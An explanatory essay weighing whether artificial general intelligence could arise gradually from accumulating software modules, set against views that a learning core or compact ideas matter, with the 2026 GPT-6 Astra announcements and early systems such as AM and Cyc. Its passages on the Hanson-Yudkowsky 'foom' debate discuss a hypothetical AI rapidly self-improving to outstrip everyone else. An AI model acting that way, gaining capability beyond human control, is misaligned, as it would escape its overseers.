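# Could artificial general intelligence emerge gradually from a growing software system?

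## What does it mean for AGI to emerge from growing software?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the mental tasks people can do, at about human level or better. On one view, it could emerge gradually as a large software system gains more code, more tools, more stored knowledge and better-trained models. Each addition would be worth making because it made the system useful for something new. Eventually the system would be able to do most of what people can do, without anyone having made a single decisive breakthrough in understanding intelligence.

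On the rival view, general intelligence depends on one decisive idea, and a system without it won't become generally intelligent by growing. Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence contains an early version of this view. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (September 2026), Brockman recounts Turing's argument that nobody can write down all the rules for answering questions, so someone should build a "child machine" that learns, and teach it with rewards and punishments. Brockman had asked to do AI research as a student at Harvard, but he saw the hand-coded language software of the day and decided it would never scale to AGI.

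The field has more or less adopted Turing's idea of machines that learn, since training now supplies most of what the leading AI systems can do. People who think AGI depends on a decisive idea can therefore hold that the field already has it and the rest is accumulation. Others can agree that learning was decisive but think another idea of the same size is still missing. Only this second group disagrees that AGI could emerge through gradual growth from here.

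### What can grow

In *AI Architecture*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson lists what goes into an AI system: computer hardware, other hardware (such as a robot's body), access to data, an architecture, parameter settings and hand-made software. The parameter settings, which most people call weights, are numbers inside the model that are set by training rather than by hand.

Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant built on a language model. In January the team adds a calendar tool, a few hundred lines of code that let the model read and book appointments. In March it connects a legal database. In June it replaces the model with a retrained one. Staff would say that the assistant grew each time, though the first change added code, the second added data the assistant could use, and the third changed the model itself.

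| Part | In the assistant | What growth looks like |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hardware | The servers that run the model | More chips, or faster ones |
| Data | Training text; the legal records | More text to train on, more records to look up |
| Architecture | The layout of the neural network | Usually a new design in place of the old one |
| Weights | The numbers inside the model | A new training run, often of a larger model |
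| Hand-made software | The calendar tool, the prompts, the control logic | More code |

The calendar tool enlarges the codebase, the system's source code. It is also a module, a part that does one kind of task and that the team can improve or replace separately. It is part of the scaffold (or harness), the software around the model, which also includes the prompts, memory and control logic. The legal database adds stored knowledge, and it is a knowledge base if it holds facts and rules in a form that a program can reason with. Neither addition changes the model's weights, so the assistant runs on a frozen model from January to June.

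A retrained model "grows" only in a looser sense. If the team trains it from scratch, the data and the training code carry over, but none of the old model's weights do. Similarly, across the whole field, Hanson points out in a post on Overcoming Bias that AI developers repeatedly start over with new architectures instead of building on old systems. Know-how can therefore accumulate across the field for decades without any individual system lasting very long, which differs from the picture of one program that grows until it is general.

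A new part can also make older ones redundant or even harmful. Brockman told Stratechery that for about two years the industry was in a "connector era", when somebody had to write a specific connector for each piece of software an AI was to use. The calendar tool is one such connector. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can work a screen, keyboard and mouse well enough that Brockman calls it almost a "universal connector", and a model like that could make January's calendar code redundant in June. OpenAI staff had also spent much of 2026 writing agent skills, which are reusable packages of instructions that show a model how to do a given job. With Astra, Brockman said, a number of these are "net negative", meaning the model does better without them. He gave no figures and had a model to promote, but people don't usually invent admissions that their own company's work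 went stale within months. He still wants engineers to write skills and fixed controls, though he expects some of them, like training wheels, to become a hindrance later.

In the same interview Brockman called it a detail whether an AI's memory sits in its weights or in a scratchpad where it writes notes. If the question is whether a finished system deserves the name AGI, that seems right. For a forecast it's wrong. A programmer can add a scratchpad in days, while memory inside the weights may need a new training method that nobody has yet. (Scratchpads have gone "unreasonably far", in his words, where two years earlier people would have asked for models that can take in very long texts at once.)

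### Three claims that sound like one

Someone who says that AGI will emerge gradually may mean any of these:

- Capability rises smoothly. A chart of what AI can do, drawn against time, has no cliffs.
- Many contributions produce it. No one advance accounts for most of the rise.
- No new principle is needed. Present methods, extended far enough, will do.

One of these three claims can be true without the others, but they are easy to confuse, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for all three.

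A smooth rise in capability can't show that the field needs no more new principles. Brockman, crediting the futurist Ray Kurzweil, describes progress as an exponential curve from a distance and a series of paradigm shifts up close. In that picture, capability rises smoothly because new principles keep turning up. A smooth rise also doesn't show that many advances contributed, since a single idea could account for all of it if exploiting that idea took thirty years of steadily cheaper chips.

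Many small contributions can also produce a jump in what the software can do. Suppose the assistant must prepare a court filing in ten steps, and one bad step spoils the filing. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole job succeeds about 11% of the time (0.8 to the tenth power). At 90% per step, it succeeds about 35% of the time, and at 99%, about 90%. Dozens of engineers can therefore spend a year making small fixes, and the staff will see a useless feature become a dependable one.

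Whether AGI needs a new principle is a separate question from whether it comes from many small contributions. In Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* (April 2026), Brockman said the debate about how far text models can go is over: "it is going to go to AGI". He was claiming that the field already has the right kind of model, which could be true whether the remaining progress comes from a series of small improvements or one enormous training run. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reported that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation, in its largest run so far. If a firm reached AGI by spending more than anyone else on a known method, it would have needed no new principle, but most of the progress would have come from one contribution.

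Hanson holds the opposite combination of views. He thinks that large language models would not become AGI just from more hardware and data, and that better architectures are also needed. But he expects these to come at about the historical rate and with about the historical lumpiness, meaning the degree to which progress comes from a few large advances rather than many small ones. He is therefore a gradualist who denies that present principles suffice, so the argument that "scaling isn't enough" does not count against his position.

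Of the three, the idea of AGI emerging from growing software depends most on there being many contributions. It can hold even if progress is uneven, and probably even if a few new principles are needed, provided that each is one useful addition among many and progress on the rest of the system doesn't depend on it.

Writers on AI use "hard takeoff" for two things, which *Sudden emergence*, a wiki entry, separates with terms it credits to the researcher Ben Garfinkel. Sudden emergence is a jump to AGI, in which years of mostly inconsequential systems are followed by an extremely capable one. An explosive aftermath is very fast growth once AGI exists. A forecast of explosive growth therefore doesn't rule out a gradual arrival. The company's assistant might need twenty years of additions to reach human level, then far surpass it within another year because it can now do AI research. It is also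 possible that a laboratory stumbles on AGI overnight but has too few chips to get any further. Hanson makes a related distinction between an AI with a wide range of human-level abilities and an AI that is good at finding new AI architectures, and he notes that either could come first.

### Definitions without a date

If AGI does arrive by accumulation, it should be hard to say when. The published definitions bear this out, each in its own way.

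OpenAI's charter counts a system as AGI if it works autonomously and does better than people at "most economically valuable work". "Most" suggests a threshold of half, but it is unclear how the total would be measured. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation researcher at the University of Sydney, objects in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. These change over time, and cheap AI is one of the causes. OpenAI has also used a shorter definition, systems that are "generally smarter than humans". Johnson asks which humans, smarter at what, and with which tools and memory. Tools matter for the company's assistant, which may beat a junior lawyer with the legal database connected and lose without it.

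*A Definition of AGI* (2025) tries to set a numerical threshold for AGI. Todd explains in *Do we already have AGI?* that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and more than twenty others wanted something firmer than "a wide range of tasks", so they listed ten cognitive abilities and measured AI against people on each. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in versatility and proficiency, which corresponds to a score of 100%. *A Definition of AGI* gives GPT-4 27% and GPT-5 57%, with good marks for knowledge and very poor ones for storing long-term memories. In principle, this definition gives a date for AGI's arrival, but a system at 95% could already have changed most office work, and nothing special need happen on the day it gains the last five points. The paper tests narrow abilities separately because a system can get through a broad task by compensating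 for what it lacks. A database added to make up for poor memory looks a lot like compensation, so some of the growth that staff would notice might add few points to the assistant's score.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs puzzle tests that are easy for people and have been hard for AI, is even stricter about additions. The foundation defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. By that definition, an addition brings a system closer to AGI only if it helps the system learn. The calendar tool doesn't do this by itself, because the skill came from the programmers. Someone who holds this definition and someone who holds OpenAI's could watch the same assistant grow for ten years and disagree about whether it had come any closer to AGI.

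Other definitions treat AGI as a matter of degree. Google DeepMind grades it in five levels, according to *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* ("What would count as AGI really arriving?") by 吴 (2026). The article also reports the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's view that AGI will blend into growth already under way, so that even in hindsight nobody will be able to identify a point where the growth curve bends. The consultancy Forrester uses four stages, and its *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* says that Astra has reached the lowest. Forrester published its criteria a year in advance, which most others have not done. The lowest stage is fairly demanding, since a system must carry out connected tasks over several days, notice gaps in its own knowledge and refine its work through memory and self-criticism. But the system need only be effective "within a specific domain under close supervision",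 which is an odd limit for something called "general".

### The announcements of September 2026

Brockman presented Astra to reporters on 3 September 2026 and closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he left it to others to judge whether the model qualifies and added "I think we're there". At the same briefing he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", words that *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) highlights. He told Stratechery that OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, and that "it hasn't played out like that at all". He thought most people's threshold would fall at the previous model, at Astra or at the next one. On this account, AGI arrives gradually, as successive models pass different people's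 thresholds over a year or two.

Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote: "From ChatGPT to o1 to Astra in 4 years. AGI has arrived." (o1 was an earlier OpenAI model.) Duprey (2026), in *Jensen Huang Declares "AGI Has Arrived"*, compares the post with Huang's remarks to investors on 26 August that AGI already existed "for many tasks" and that such milestones were "kind of senseless". TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* notes that he had also declared AGI in March, citing the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. Three announcements in six months are consistent with AGI having no clear date, but also with Huang's interest in selling chips, the number of which he gave in his post. The post listed a
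series of trained models and the hardware behind them, and did not mention a growing codebase.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither man had tied his statement to a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and that no generally accepted test for AGI exists. It therefore compared Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed. These include Turing's imitation game, the Lovelace Test (whether a machine can originate something that its designers can't account for), Nils Nilsson's employment test, and a list of ten very different tasks from Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who would take eight successes as strong evidence of generality.

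Astra's results are uneven. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. It scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of complex professional tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which is closer to ordinary office procedure. Nobody had tested Astra on some of the other proposed dimensions, and the society cites evidence from earlier GPT models for the imitation game and the Lovelace Test. Even when Astra scored 99.9% on ARC Prize's newest puzzle games in its better harness, ARC Prize declined to call it AGI. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that the "general" in AGI probably rules out any single test.

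The AGI Society also argued that abilities spread over several AI systems don't automatically belong to any one of them. Within days of the two announcements, OpenAI published an AI-written proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that a more capable internal model, not Astra, produced the proof, and that Astra then put it into a form that a computer can check. It also becomes harder to tell where a growing assistant ends whenever the team connects something to it. If the assistant passes a hard legal question to another firm's specialist model and gets the answer back, the work could count as the assistant's under an OpenAI-style definition, but as the other model's under a test of cognitive abilities.

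## Why might adding part after part be enough?

Robin Hanson worked out much of the case for intelligence by accumulation while arguing against "foom", a sudden jump in AI capability that he and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated in 2008. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reproduces Yudkowsky's summary of his position, which is that AI development will probably bring a "fast, local increase in capability" that takes weeks or hours and leaves a single AI far smarter than anything else around. In 2014 Hanson responded to *Superintelligence*, in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom took a similar event seriously, with a post on Overcoming Bias called *I Still Don't Get Foom*. Because of his view of what intelligence consists of, Hanson couldn't see how one project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources could become better at improving software than everyone else put together.

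Without the quarrel over speed, that view comes to five premises:

1. Intelligence is ability at mental tasks, averaged over many tasks.
2. Human brains do these tasks by combining many specialised modules, which evolution has honed.
3. Computers also do mental tasks by combining modules, and people keep adding to the stock.
4. A system that does well across a wide range of tasks probably needs thousands of good modules.
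5. No single part, the overall architecture included, matters so much that improving it could stand in for improving the rest.

If all five are true, software will reach human level once the world's libraries contain good enough modules for most of what people do, and no single module has to be special.

### How the argument works

Hanson defines intelligence as an average over mental tasks, so each useful module added to a system makes it more intelligent. Suppose someone scores a system on 1,000 tasks, each out of 100, and takes the mean. A new module that lifts one score from 0 to 80 lifts the mean by only 0.08 points, but by this definition the system is now more intelligent. The definition doesn't give a rate, though. Developers might need thirty years or three thousand to cover all the tasks. The definition also allows for a single improvement that lifts every score at once.

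One objection to the premise about brains is that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which seems to suggest a single general ability. Psychologists call the common factor *g*. Hanson answers that *g* would show up even if modules varied independently, because most tasks use many of them. He doesn't give the arithmetic, but a simple example illustrates it. Suppose a brain has 1,000 modules whose quality varies independently from person to person. Each task uses 300 of them at random, and the score is their sum. Two tasks will then share about 90 modules (300 × 300 / 1,000), so their scores will correlate at 90/300, or 0.3. If each task uses 600 modules, the correlation is 0.6. Every pair of tasks correlates, even though the model includes no general ability. Real brains may not work like this, but the example shows that *g* is weak evidence against modules.

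Hanson also thinks that human modules aren't very different from those of other primates. They differ enough for people to pass innovations on to one another, and he credits our success to this ability. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, from September 2019, he said that language and culture seem to have come from several modest improvements to the brain. Evidence of an important architectural difference between human and other primate brains would give him reason to change his view of intelligence.

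Software developers can improve a module, add a new one or find a new way to combine old ones, and selling the result helps to pay for the next improvement. But Hanson acknowledges that software is fragile and depends on its context, so developers spend much of their effort on new modules that resemble old ones but work in slightly different circumstances. They try to avoid this by writing more abstract code, which is hard. Hanson doesn't derive the figure of "thousands of good modules", and if every change of circumstances needs its own module, human-level breadth could take millions.

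Hanson's claim that no single part matters very much draws on his nine years as an AI researcher. In that time he never saw one reasonable architecture do hugely better than another, and getting lots of detail right mattered more. He also gives a historical example in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), which collects the 2008 exchange. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. By 1968 his team could show an audience in San Francisco the first computer mouse the public had seen, along with hypertext and video conferencing. If a few key insights were enough, this team should have made much faster progress than everyone else. Instead, it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed, and its tools never made it radically productive, even at improving the tools. Hanson concluded that tools also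 need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

In the 2014 post, he compares someone waiting for a superintelligence to someone in the year 1000 who has heard that "industry" is coming and that it involves iron and coal. Industry actually took thousands of inventions in thousands of places, but this person might picture it as a single object that a blacksmith could forge.

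Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, names the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as the most prominent supporter of the view that the mind is a wide collection of fairly static special-purpose programs, citing his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*. In 1968 Minsky had defined AI as the science of making machines do tasks that would require intelligence if people did them. Like Hanson's average, this definition depends only on which tasks get done. Many researchers at the time took it to mean that their work would be finished once they had written human skills as rules and stored human knowledge in databases. AI textbooks often left out learning until the mid-1980s.

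Hanson's version is more robust. He spreads the work over a whole economy, whereas early AI researchers had hoped to do it in a laboratory. His premises also don't require a person to write each module by hand, so a module could be a trained model.

### What became of "centuries"

Hanson expected this to be slow. In 2014 he wrote that people weren't very good at writing software to compete with the modules in human brains, and were bad at making software that makes software. He thought this would improve as hardware got cheaper and libraries grew, and that software might rival human abilities "in centuries". Five years later he told AI Impacts that human-level AI was probably at least a century away and perhaps several. He reasoned partly that if the field had needed decades to get halfway, it was unlikely to cover the other half in five years. The experienced researchers he knew of also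 all thought human-level AI wasn't close.

That forecast now looks badly wrong. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, current AGI forecasts run from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and the people who give later dates mostly expect the present approach to fail. FutureSearch, which tracks individual forecasters, found that everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved their date for AGI earlier, though only one of them had done so during 2025. Forecasters could all be wrong, but by September 2026 people were arguing about whether AGI had already arrived, which would be strange if it were still a century away.

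The miss has two possible explanations. Perhaps the stock of modules grew just as Hanson described, only much faster. Or perhaps most of the new ability didn't come from adding modules. Hanson himself has supplied evidence for the second. In *Foom Update*, a later post on Overcoming Bias, he granted that recent AI systems had used relatively simple architectures and basic algorithms, with enormous numbers of parameters and very large datasets, and had done well on "an impressively wide range of tasks". He still thought advanced AGI was a long way off, and that the systems were far from replacing people in any substantial fraction of their work. (That second judgement has aged as well, to go by Astra's results on professional tasks.)

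Someone who believed all five premises in 2014 shouldn't have expected a simple architecture to become broadly capable so quickly. Cheaper hardware explains some of this, and Hanson always said that good software ideas tend to become practical only when hardware improves. But cheaper hardware doesn't explain why the same few ideas work for translation, programming and law. That most weakens the premise that there is no single place to improve.

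### One core or thousands of modules

A commenter on the 2014 Overcoming Bias post had already identified this premise as the crux. Hanson had written that a project could become much better at learning only by becoming better at hundreds of specific kinds of learning. The commenter doubted this, arguing that if intelligence has a simple core, such as a universal learning algorithm, and there is a general trick for applying that core to different subjects, then improving either would improve every "module" at once.

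In the thousand-task example, a better module that adds 10 points on one task raises the mean score by 0.01. A better core that adds 1 point on every task raises it by 1, as much as a hundred of those modules, so a developer who could make either improvement should work on the core.

Another commenter pointed out that people can find someone's address without an address database in their heads, because they understand the question and know roughly how to look it up. On this view, a general intelligence needs few modules of its own because it can find or make the ones it lacks.

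In his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky adds a feedback loop. Replying to Hanson's list of things that let one competitor pull ahead of others, he proposed "recursivity", meaning how fast a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of improvement. Yudkowsky thought factors of this kind explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team didn't. That seems fair for Engelbart, because the mouse helped engineers work faster but left their brains as they were, so the loop was weak. Hanson still didn't see why an AI should have more of a cumulative advantage than a human team with good tools.

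Neuroscientists and psychologists have their own version of the dispute. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides and John Tooby hold that the brain contains many innate programs, each adapted to one problem our ancestors faced, such as recognising faces or choosing a mate. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, an essay for the forum LessWrong, argues instead that genes supply the learning machinery, a rough layout and a few simple circuits, and that learning supplies everything else. One argument for this view is that the genome is far too small to list the human brain's roughly 100 trillion connections, though genes can specify every connection in a brain of a thousand neurons or fewer.

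The essay's best experimental evidence is from 2000, when Sharma and colleagues rerouted nerves from the eyes of ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. That region developed the feature detectors typical of visual cortex, and the ferrets could see with it, though not quite as well as normal ferrets. In brain scans published in 2011, Thaler and colleagues similarly found that blind people who had learned to find their way by echoes processed the echoes mainly in cortex that sighted people use for vision, where evolution can't have built an echo module.

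These results count against innate modules but not against modules as such. Anatomists have known for a century that the same cortical regions do the same jobs in nearly everyone. The essay's explanation is that the cortex consists of general-purpose units which learning gradually fills with specialised contents. If so, Hanson was right that a capable brain relies on a great many honed modules, but wrong to infer that somebody has to improve each of them separately, because one learning process made them all.

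But the ferret results don't show that the learning process is simple. It may have taken hundreds of millions of years to evolve, and a rule that works everywhere in the cortex could still be long and detailed. Chollet thinks both extreme pictures of the mind are probably wrong. No learner can do well on every conceivable problem, so a learner that does well on ours must start with suitable assumptions. A child who already expects objects to persist when out of sight, for example, needs less experience to learn where the toys are. Developmental psychologists have proposed four groups of these assumptions for human infants, concerning objects, agents with goals, small numbers, and basic geometry, which would make the core itself a small collection of parts.

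Evidence from AI development partly supports each side. Hanson's picture of growing libraries suggests that developers should reuse a lot from one system to the next, but they tend to start over, which a commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* counted as evidence for Yudkowsky. Broad ability has also come from one kind of training, as Yudkowsky's view would suggest. But he had expected fast gains to require an AI that rewrote itself, and he later acknowledged that capabilities had grown a great deal without one. In *Foom Update*, Hanson fairly noted that the new systems had done "basically zero self-reflection or self-improvement", and that the best were not much better than the second and third best. So far, there seems to be something like a core behind this broad ability, and several companies have been gradually improving it at the same time.

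That outcome fits gradual growth better than it fits Hanson's explanation of it. If the core improves a little every few months, the system can still grow gradually, because anyone building an assistant can add the newer version when it comes out. But the core now matters far more than the other parts. If most of the system's abilities depend on it, a thousand new modules could add rather little in a year when the core doesn't improve.

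### More with less

The other main objection would apply even if Hanson were right about everything above. If developers assembled modules for nearly every task, the result might still be just a large collection of skills rather than an intelligent system.

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) uses the complex-systems definition of emergence, which is narrower than the everyday one. Under this definition, a codebase that grew part by part until it could do everything people do might never have had an emergent property. The flow of water is emergent because a physicist can predict it from bulk properties such as mass and pressure, without tracking individual molecules. A surprising jump in ability isn't enough. In one of the paper's examples, a program does nothing useful until somebody writes the final control loop, and then it suddenly works, but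 only because the program is now complete.

They then distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence. A system has emergent intelligence if it uses compact ideas to solve a broad range of problems, often by analogy. For example, a physicist who has learned the inverse-square law for gravity can reuse it for electric charge and sound. A calculator contains many efficient procedures for arithmetic, but it can't draw an analogy between two of them or adapt one to a new purpose, and nobody considers it intelligent. Adding more calculators achieves "more with more", while a gifted mathematician does "more with less" despite typically being rather poor at arithmetic.

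Krakauer and colleagues' most concrete evidence is about instruction. Monkeys and people can both learn by trial and error which arbitrary symbols go together in which context, and similar structures form in the hippocampus as they learn. A person who hears the rule in words can form the structure within minutes, but a monkey can't. Krakauer and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated this in a language model. An agent skill looks fairly close from the outside, because a model that reads a page of instructions can immediately do a job it had been doing badly. But they would want to know what changes inside the model when it reads the page, and better performance doesn't show that.

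The mathematician has become an awkward example since 2025, now that AI models produce proofs on problems as famous as Navier–Stokes. Krakauer and colleagues can reply that a machine might reach the same theorem by "more with more", since they accept that any elegant method has a brute-force alternative. But then their objection concerns how a system gets its results and places no limit on which results it can get. They also say there is no theory yet of which tasks language models can master just by growing and which need internal reorganisation. So they haven't shown that accumulation must fall short of any particular task.

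### Skill and the cost of acquiring it

Chollet makes a related complaint in a measurable form. He defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking account of its priors (what its designers built in), its experience (how much practice it had) and how hard it was to generalise from the practice to the real task.

For the last of these he gives a formula. Let *S* be the shortest program that does the real task well enough, and *T* the shortest program that does perfectly on the practice cases. Write H for the length of the shortest code that produces a given program. Then:

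generalisation difficulty = H(*S*, given *T*) / H(*S*)

The numerator is the amount of code someone still has to write to get *S* when they already have *T*. The difficulty is 0 if *T* works unchanged on the real task and 1 if *T* is no help. It falls somewhere in between for a driving program trained only on dry roads that must now handle ice. Nobody can calculate H exactly in practice, so the formula is more useful for defining difficulty than for measuring it in real systems.

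The definition matters here because developers can increase a system's skill in two ways without improving its generalisation. They can build the answers in, as with a chatbot that has a hand-written rule for each question, or they can supply enormous amounts of data. Chollet imagines a lookup table that stores every situation in its data and treats a new one like the nearest stored one. With enough examples, it could master any video game and still be useless at everything else. His real example is OpenAI Five, which learned the game Dota 2 from 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top human players. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of the public getting access, players well below champion level found reliable ways to beat it.

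Measuring skill alone ignores how efficiently a system learns. For example, two systems sort a firm's contracts into types, and both get 95% right. They began with the same built-in knowledge, but system A needed 10,000 labelled examples to learn each type and system B needed 100. An average over tasks gives them the same score, but by Chollet's definition B is far more intelligent because it learned from fewer examples.

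Now suppose the firm starts using ten new types of contract a year, and its staff can label 5,000 examples a year. B could learn fifty new types a year, so it easily keeps up. A learns only one every two years, so it falls further behind the firm's needs every year, even though each addition improves it.

The staff could write rules that let A handle the new contracts. But the skill would then come from people, as with the calendar tool, and Chollet compares such a program to the paper on which someone writes down a proof. Seen this way, the codebase and the people who extend it learn together, as one system. Chollet notes that companies, markets and science as a whole fit many accepted definitions of intelligence, though people rarely call them intelligent. Hanson's growing library of modules, combined with the programmers of a whole economy, belongs in the same category.

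Chollet still regards general intelligence as a matter of degree. He expects that people may gradually build systems that cover the same range of tasks as a human, and gradually improve those systems' ability to generalise. He disagrees with Hanson about which quantity has to rise.

### Are people any different?

In *Emergence is Overrated*, Kilov (2026) accepts that a system of modules would lack the elegance that Krakauer and colleagues admire, but argues that most people lack it too. His best evidence is a set of 1980 experiments on analogy.

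Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, asked students how a doctor could use rays to destroy a patient's inoperable stomach tumour without destroying healthy tissue. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the tissue on the way, and weaker rays would harm neither. The answer is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour, but few people think of it unaided.

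Before the puzzle, some students read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on the roads will explode under a large force but not under a small one, so he splits up his army and sends small groups down different roads to arrive together. The puzzle has the same solution. In another version of the story, the general is organising a parade and splits up his army so that the whole country can see it. The story's second paragraph, which describes how he sends the groups down the roads, is the same in both versions apart from the ending.

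In the first three experiments, the researchers told students that the earlier story might help. Later they tested what happened without that hint.

| What the students had | Share who proposed converging rays | Figures from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No story, working aloud | 0 of 10 | Gick and Holyoak |
| Fortress story and hint, working aloud, with prompting if stuck | 10 of 10 | Gick and Holyoak |
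| No story, in writing | 8% of 50 | Gick and Holyoak |
| Fortress story and hint, in writing | 76% of 47 | Gick and Holyoak |
| Parade story and hint, in writing | 49% of 45 | Gick and Holyoak |
| Fortress story among others in a memory task, no hint | 3 of 15 | Kilov |
| Fortress story in a further experiment, no hint | 35–43% | Kilov |

The 76% includes partial answers, and 57% gave the complete solution. Kilov thinks that perhaps only one of the three students who succeeded after the memory task had really noticed the analogy. Pedone (2001) summarises this work and a 1983 follow-up in rounder figures. About 10% solve the puzzle with no story, about 30% solve it with the story, and roughly another 50% solve it once they get a hint.

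Kilov concludes that analogy is rare and difficult even for people, but people seem to be fairly good at using an analogy once they notice it. Without a hint, most students didn't think to use an answer they had read minutes earlier, which supports Kilov. With a hint, about three quarters applied an idea from warfare to medicine after a single example, which is extremely efficient learning by Chollet's standard. The parade story helped much less than the fortress story, although the general does the same thing in both. This suggests that the students were using the structure of the problem and not just copying a phrase about splitting things up.

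His evidence about experts is harder to dismiss. Surgeons' years of experience didn't predict how well they did on a keyhole surgery simulator. Only earlier practice on that simulator did. Radiologists were no better than anyone else at searching *Where's Waldo?* pictures. Chess masters lose most of their advantage in remembering positions when the pieces are placed at random. When experimenters changed the rules of bridge, better players found it harder to adapt than weaker ones, and expert accountants struggled more than novices to apply a new tax law. In 1998 Garry Kasparov drew 3–3 in a match where both players could use computers, a month after beating the same opponent 4–0 without them. Kasparov thought the computer had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

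Kilov says experts look flexible because they have usually met so many variations that cases which seem new to an observer are familiar to them. He accepts that real leaps between fields happen, such as the inverse-square law. But he argues that if we call Kasparov intelligent for a skill that consists mostly of stored patterns, we must, to be consistent, say the same of a machine with that kind of skill. He proposes that AGI may turn out to be an "archipelago of experts", made up of millions of specialised modules that each excel at one thing and share no unifying principle.

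This argument works better against Krakauer and colleagues than against Chollet. If real intelligence requires compact ideas that apply across fields, then much human expertise fails the test, which is an uncomfortable result. Chollet can accept all of Kilov's findings about experts because he locates intelligence in the ability to learn a skill, not in the finished skill. A person who plays chess well had to learn it, and could have spent the same years learning surgery or tax law. An accountant who struggles with a new tax law can study it, but an archipelago has to wait for someone to build another island to handle it.

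### Which disagreements are about the facts?

One way to tell whether a disagreement is about facts or words is to stop using the word "intelligence" and see what disagreement remains. Hanson could agree with Krakauer and colleagues on every task a system can do, and on how it does each one, and still disagree with them about whether it is intelligent. No experiment would settle that. Kilov's appeal to consistency is also mostly about word use. His findings about surgeons and chess players are facts, but we have to decide whether to use the same name for narrow skill in a machine as in a person.

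Other disagreements don't go away:

- Whether one improvement raises ability on many tasks at once. Researchers can train a better core and count the tasks that improve, and the last few years of AI have favoured the core over separate modules.
- How much data a system needs to learn a task that nobody prepared it for. This is what separates the two contract-sorting systems, and a firm could measure it in an afternoon's accounts.
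- Whether trained models contain compact ideas or only piles of special cases. Researchers who trained a model on nothing but legal moves in the board game Othello found what looked like an internal picture of the board. Krakauer and colleagues treat it as a possible case of emergence, but another team described it as a large "bag of heuristics", and there was only weak evidence that the model used the picture to choose its moves.
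- How narrow human skill really is, on which Kilov and his opponents could run more experiments like Gick and Holyoak's.

A poor choice of definition can also hide a factual question. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that definitions based on performance may be so loose that existing systems pass trivially, while Chollet's may be so closely tied to one class of puzzle that the test measures only a talent for those puzzles. Hanson's average gives too little weight to learning an unfamiliar job. This is itself a mental task, and one that people do all the time, so a system that can't do it falls short even by his definition. The average counts it as only one missing task among a thousand, although it determines whether the system can pick up the other 999 by itself or needs somebody to add them.

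## What became of the systems built to grow into general intelligence?

Several teams have tried to build an AI that would keep growing until it had general intelligence. Cyc, begun in 1984, stores common sense as statements of logic that people write by hand. NELL, begun in 2010, collected facts by reading the web. OpenCog, begun in 2008, connects several kinds of reasoning program through one shared memory, and its developers have since been rebuilding it as Hyperon. All three systems grew mostly in stored knowledge and hand-written code, rather than in the weights of one large trained model.

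### Two programs that ran out of discoveries

Cyc came out of two earlier disappointments. For his 1976 doctoral thesis at Stanford, Douglas Lenat wrote a program called the Automated Mathematician, or AM. He gave it 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 heuristics, rules of thumb for finding interesting new concepts. One heuristic was that if a concept has very few examples, a slightly more general version may be worth examining. AM kept a list of possible tasks, scored each for how promising it seemed, and always did the top one. It reached the natural numbers, the prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes).

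Lenat helped the program by reading its output as it appeared, and he gave the primes their name when he recognised them. Critics complained in 1984 that his account left out how some of the most important heuristics worked, and he never published the code. Stephen Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, recalls asking him in the early 1980s what had gone into the program and what had come out. Wolfram, who was building his own mathematical software, was unconvinced.

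AM's more interesting problem was that it stopped making discoveries. Lenat estimated that each discovery drew on about 24 heuristics and that each heuristic contributed to about 24 discoveries, so the number of discoveries would roughly equal the number of heuristics. AM couldn't write new heuristics, so its few hundred heuristics produced a few hundred discoveries, and after that it explored elementary arithmetic unproductively.

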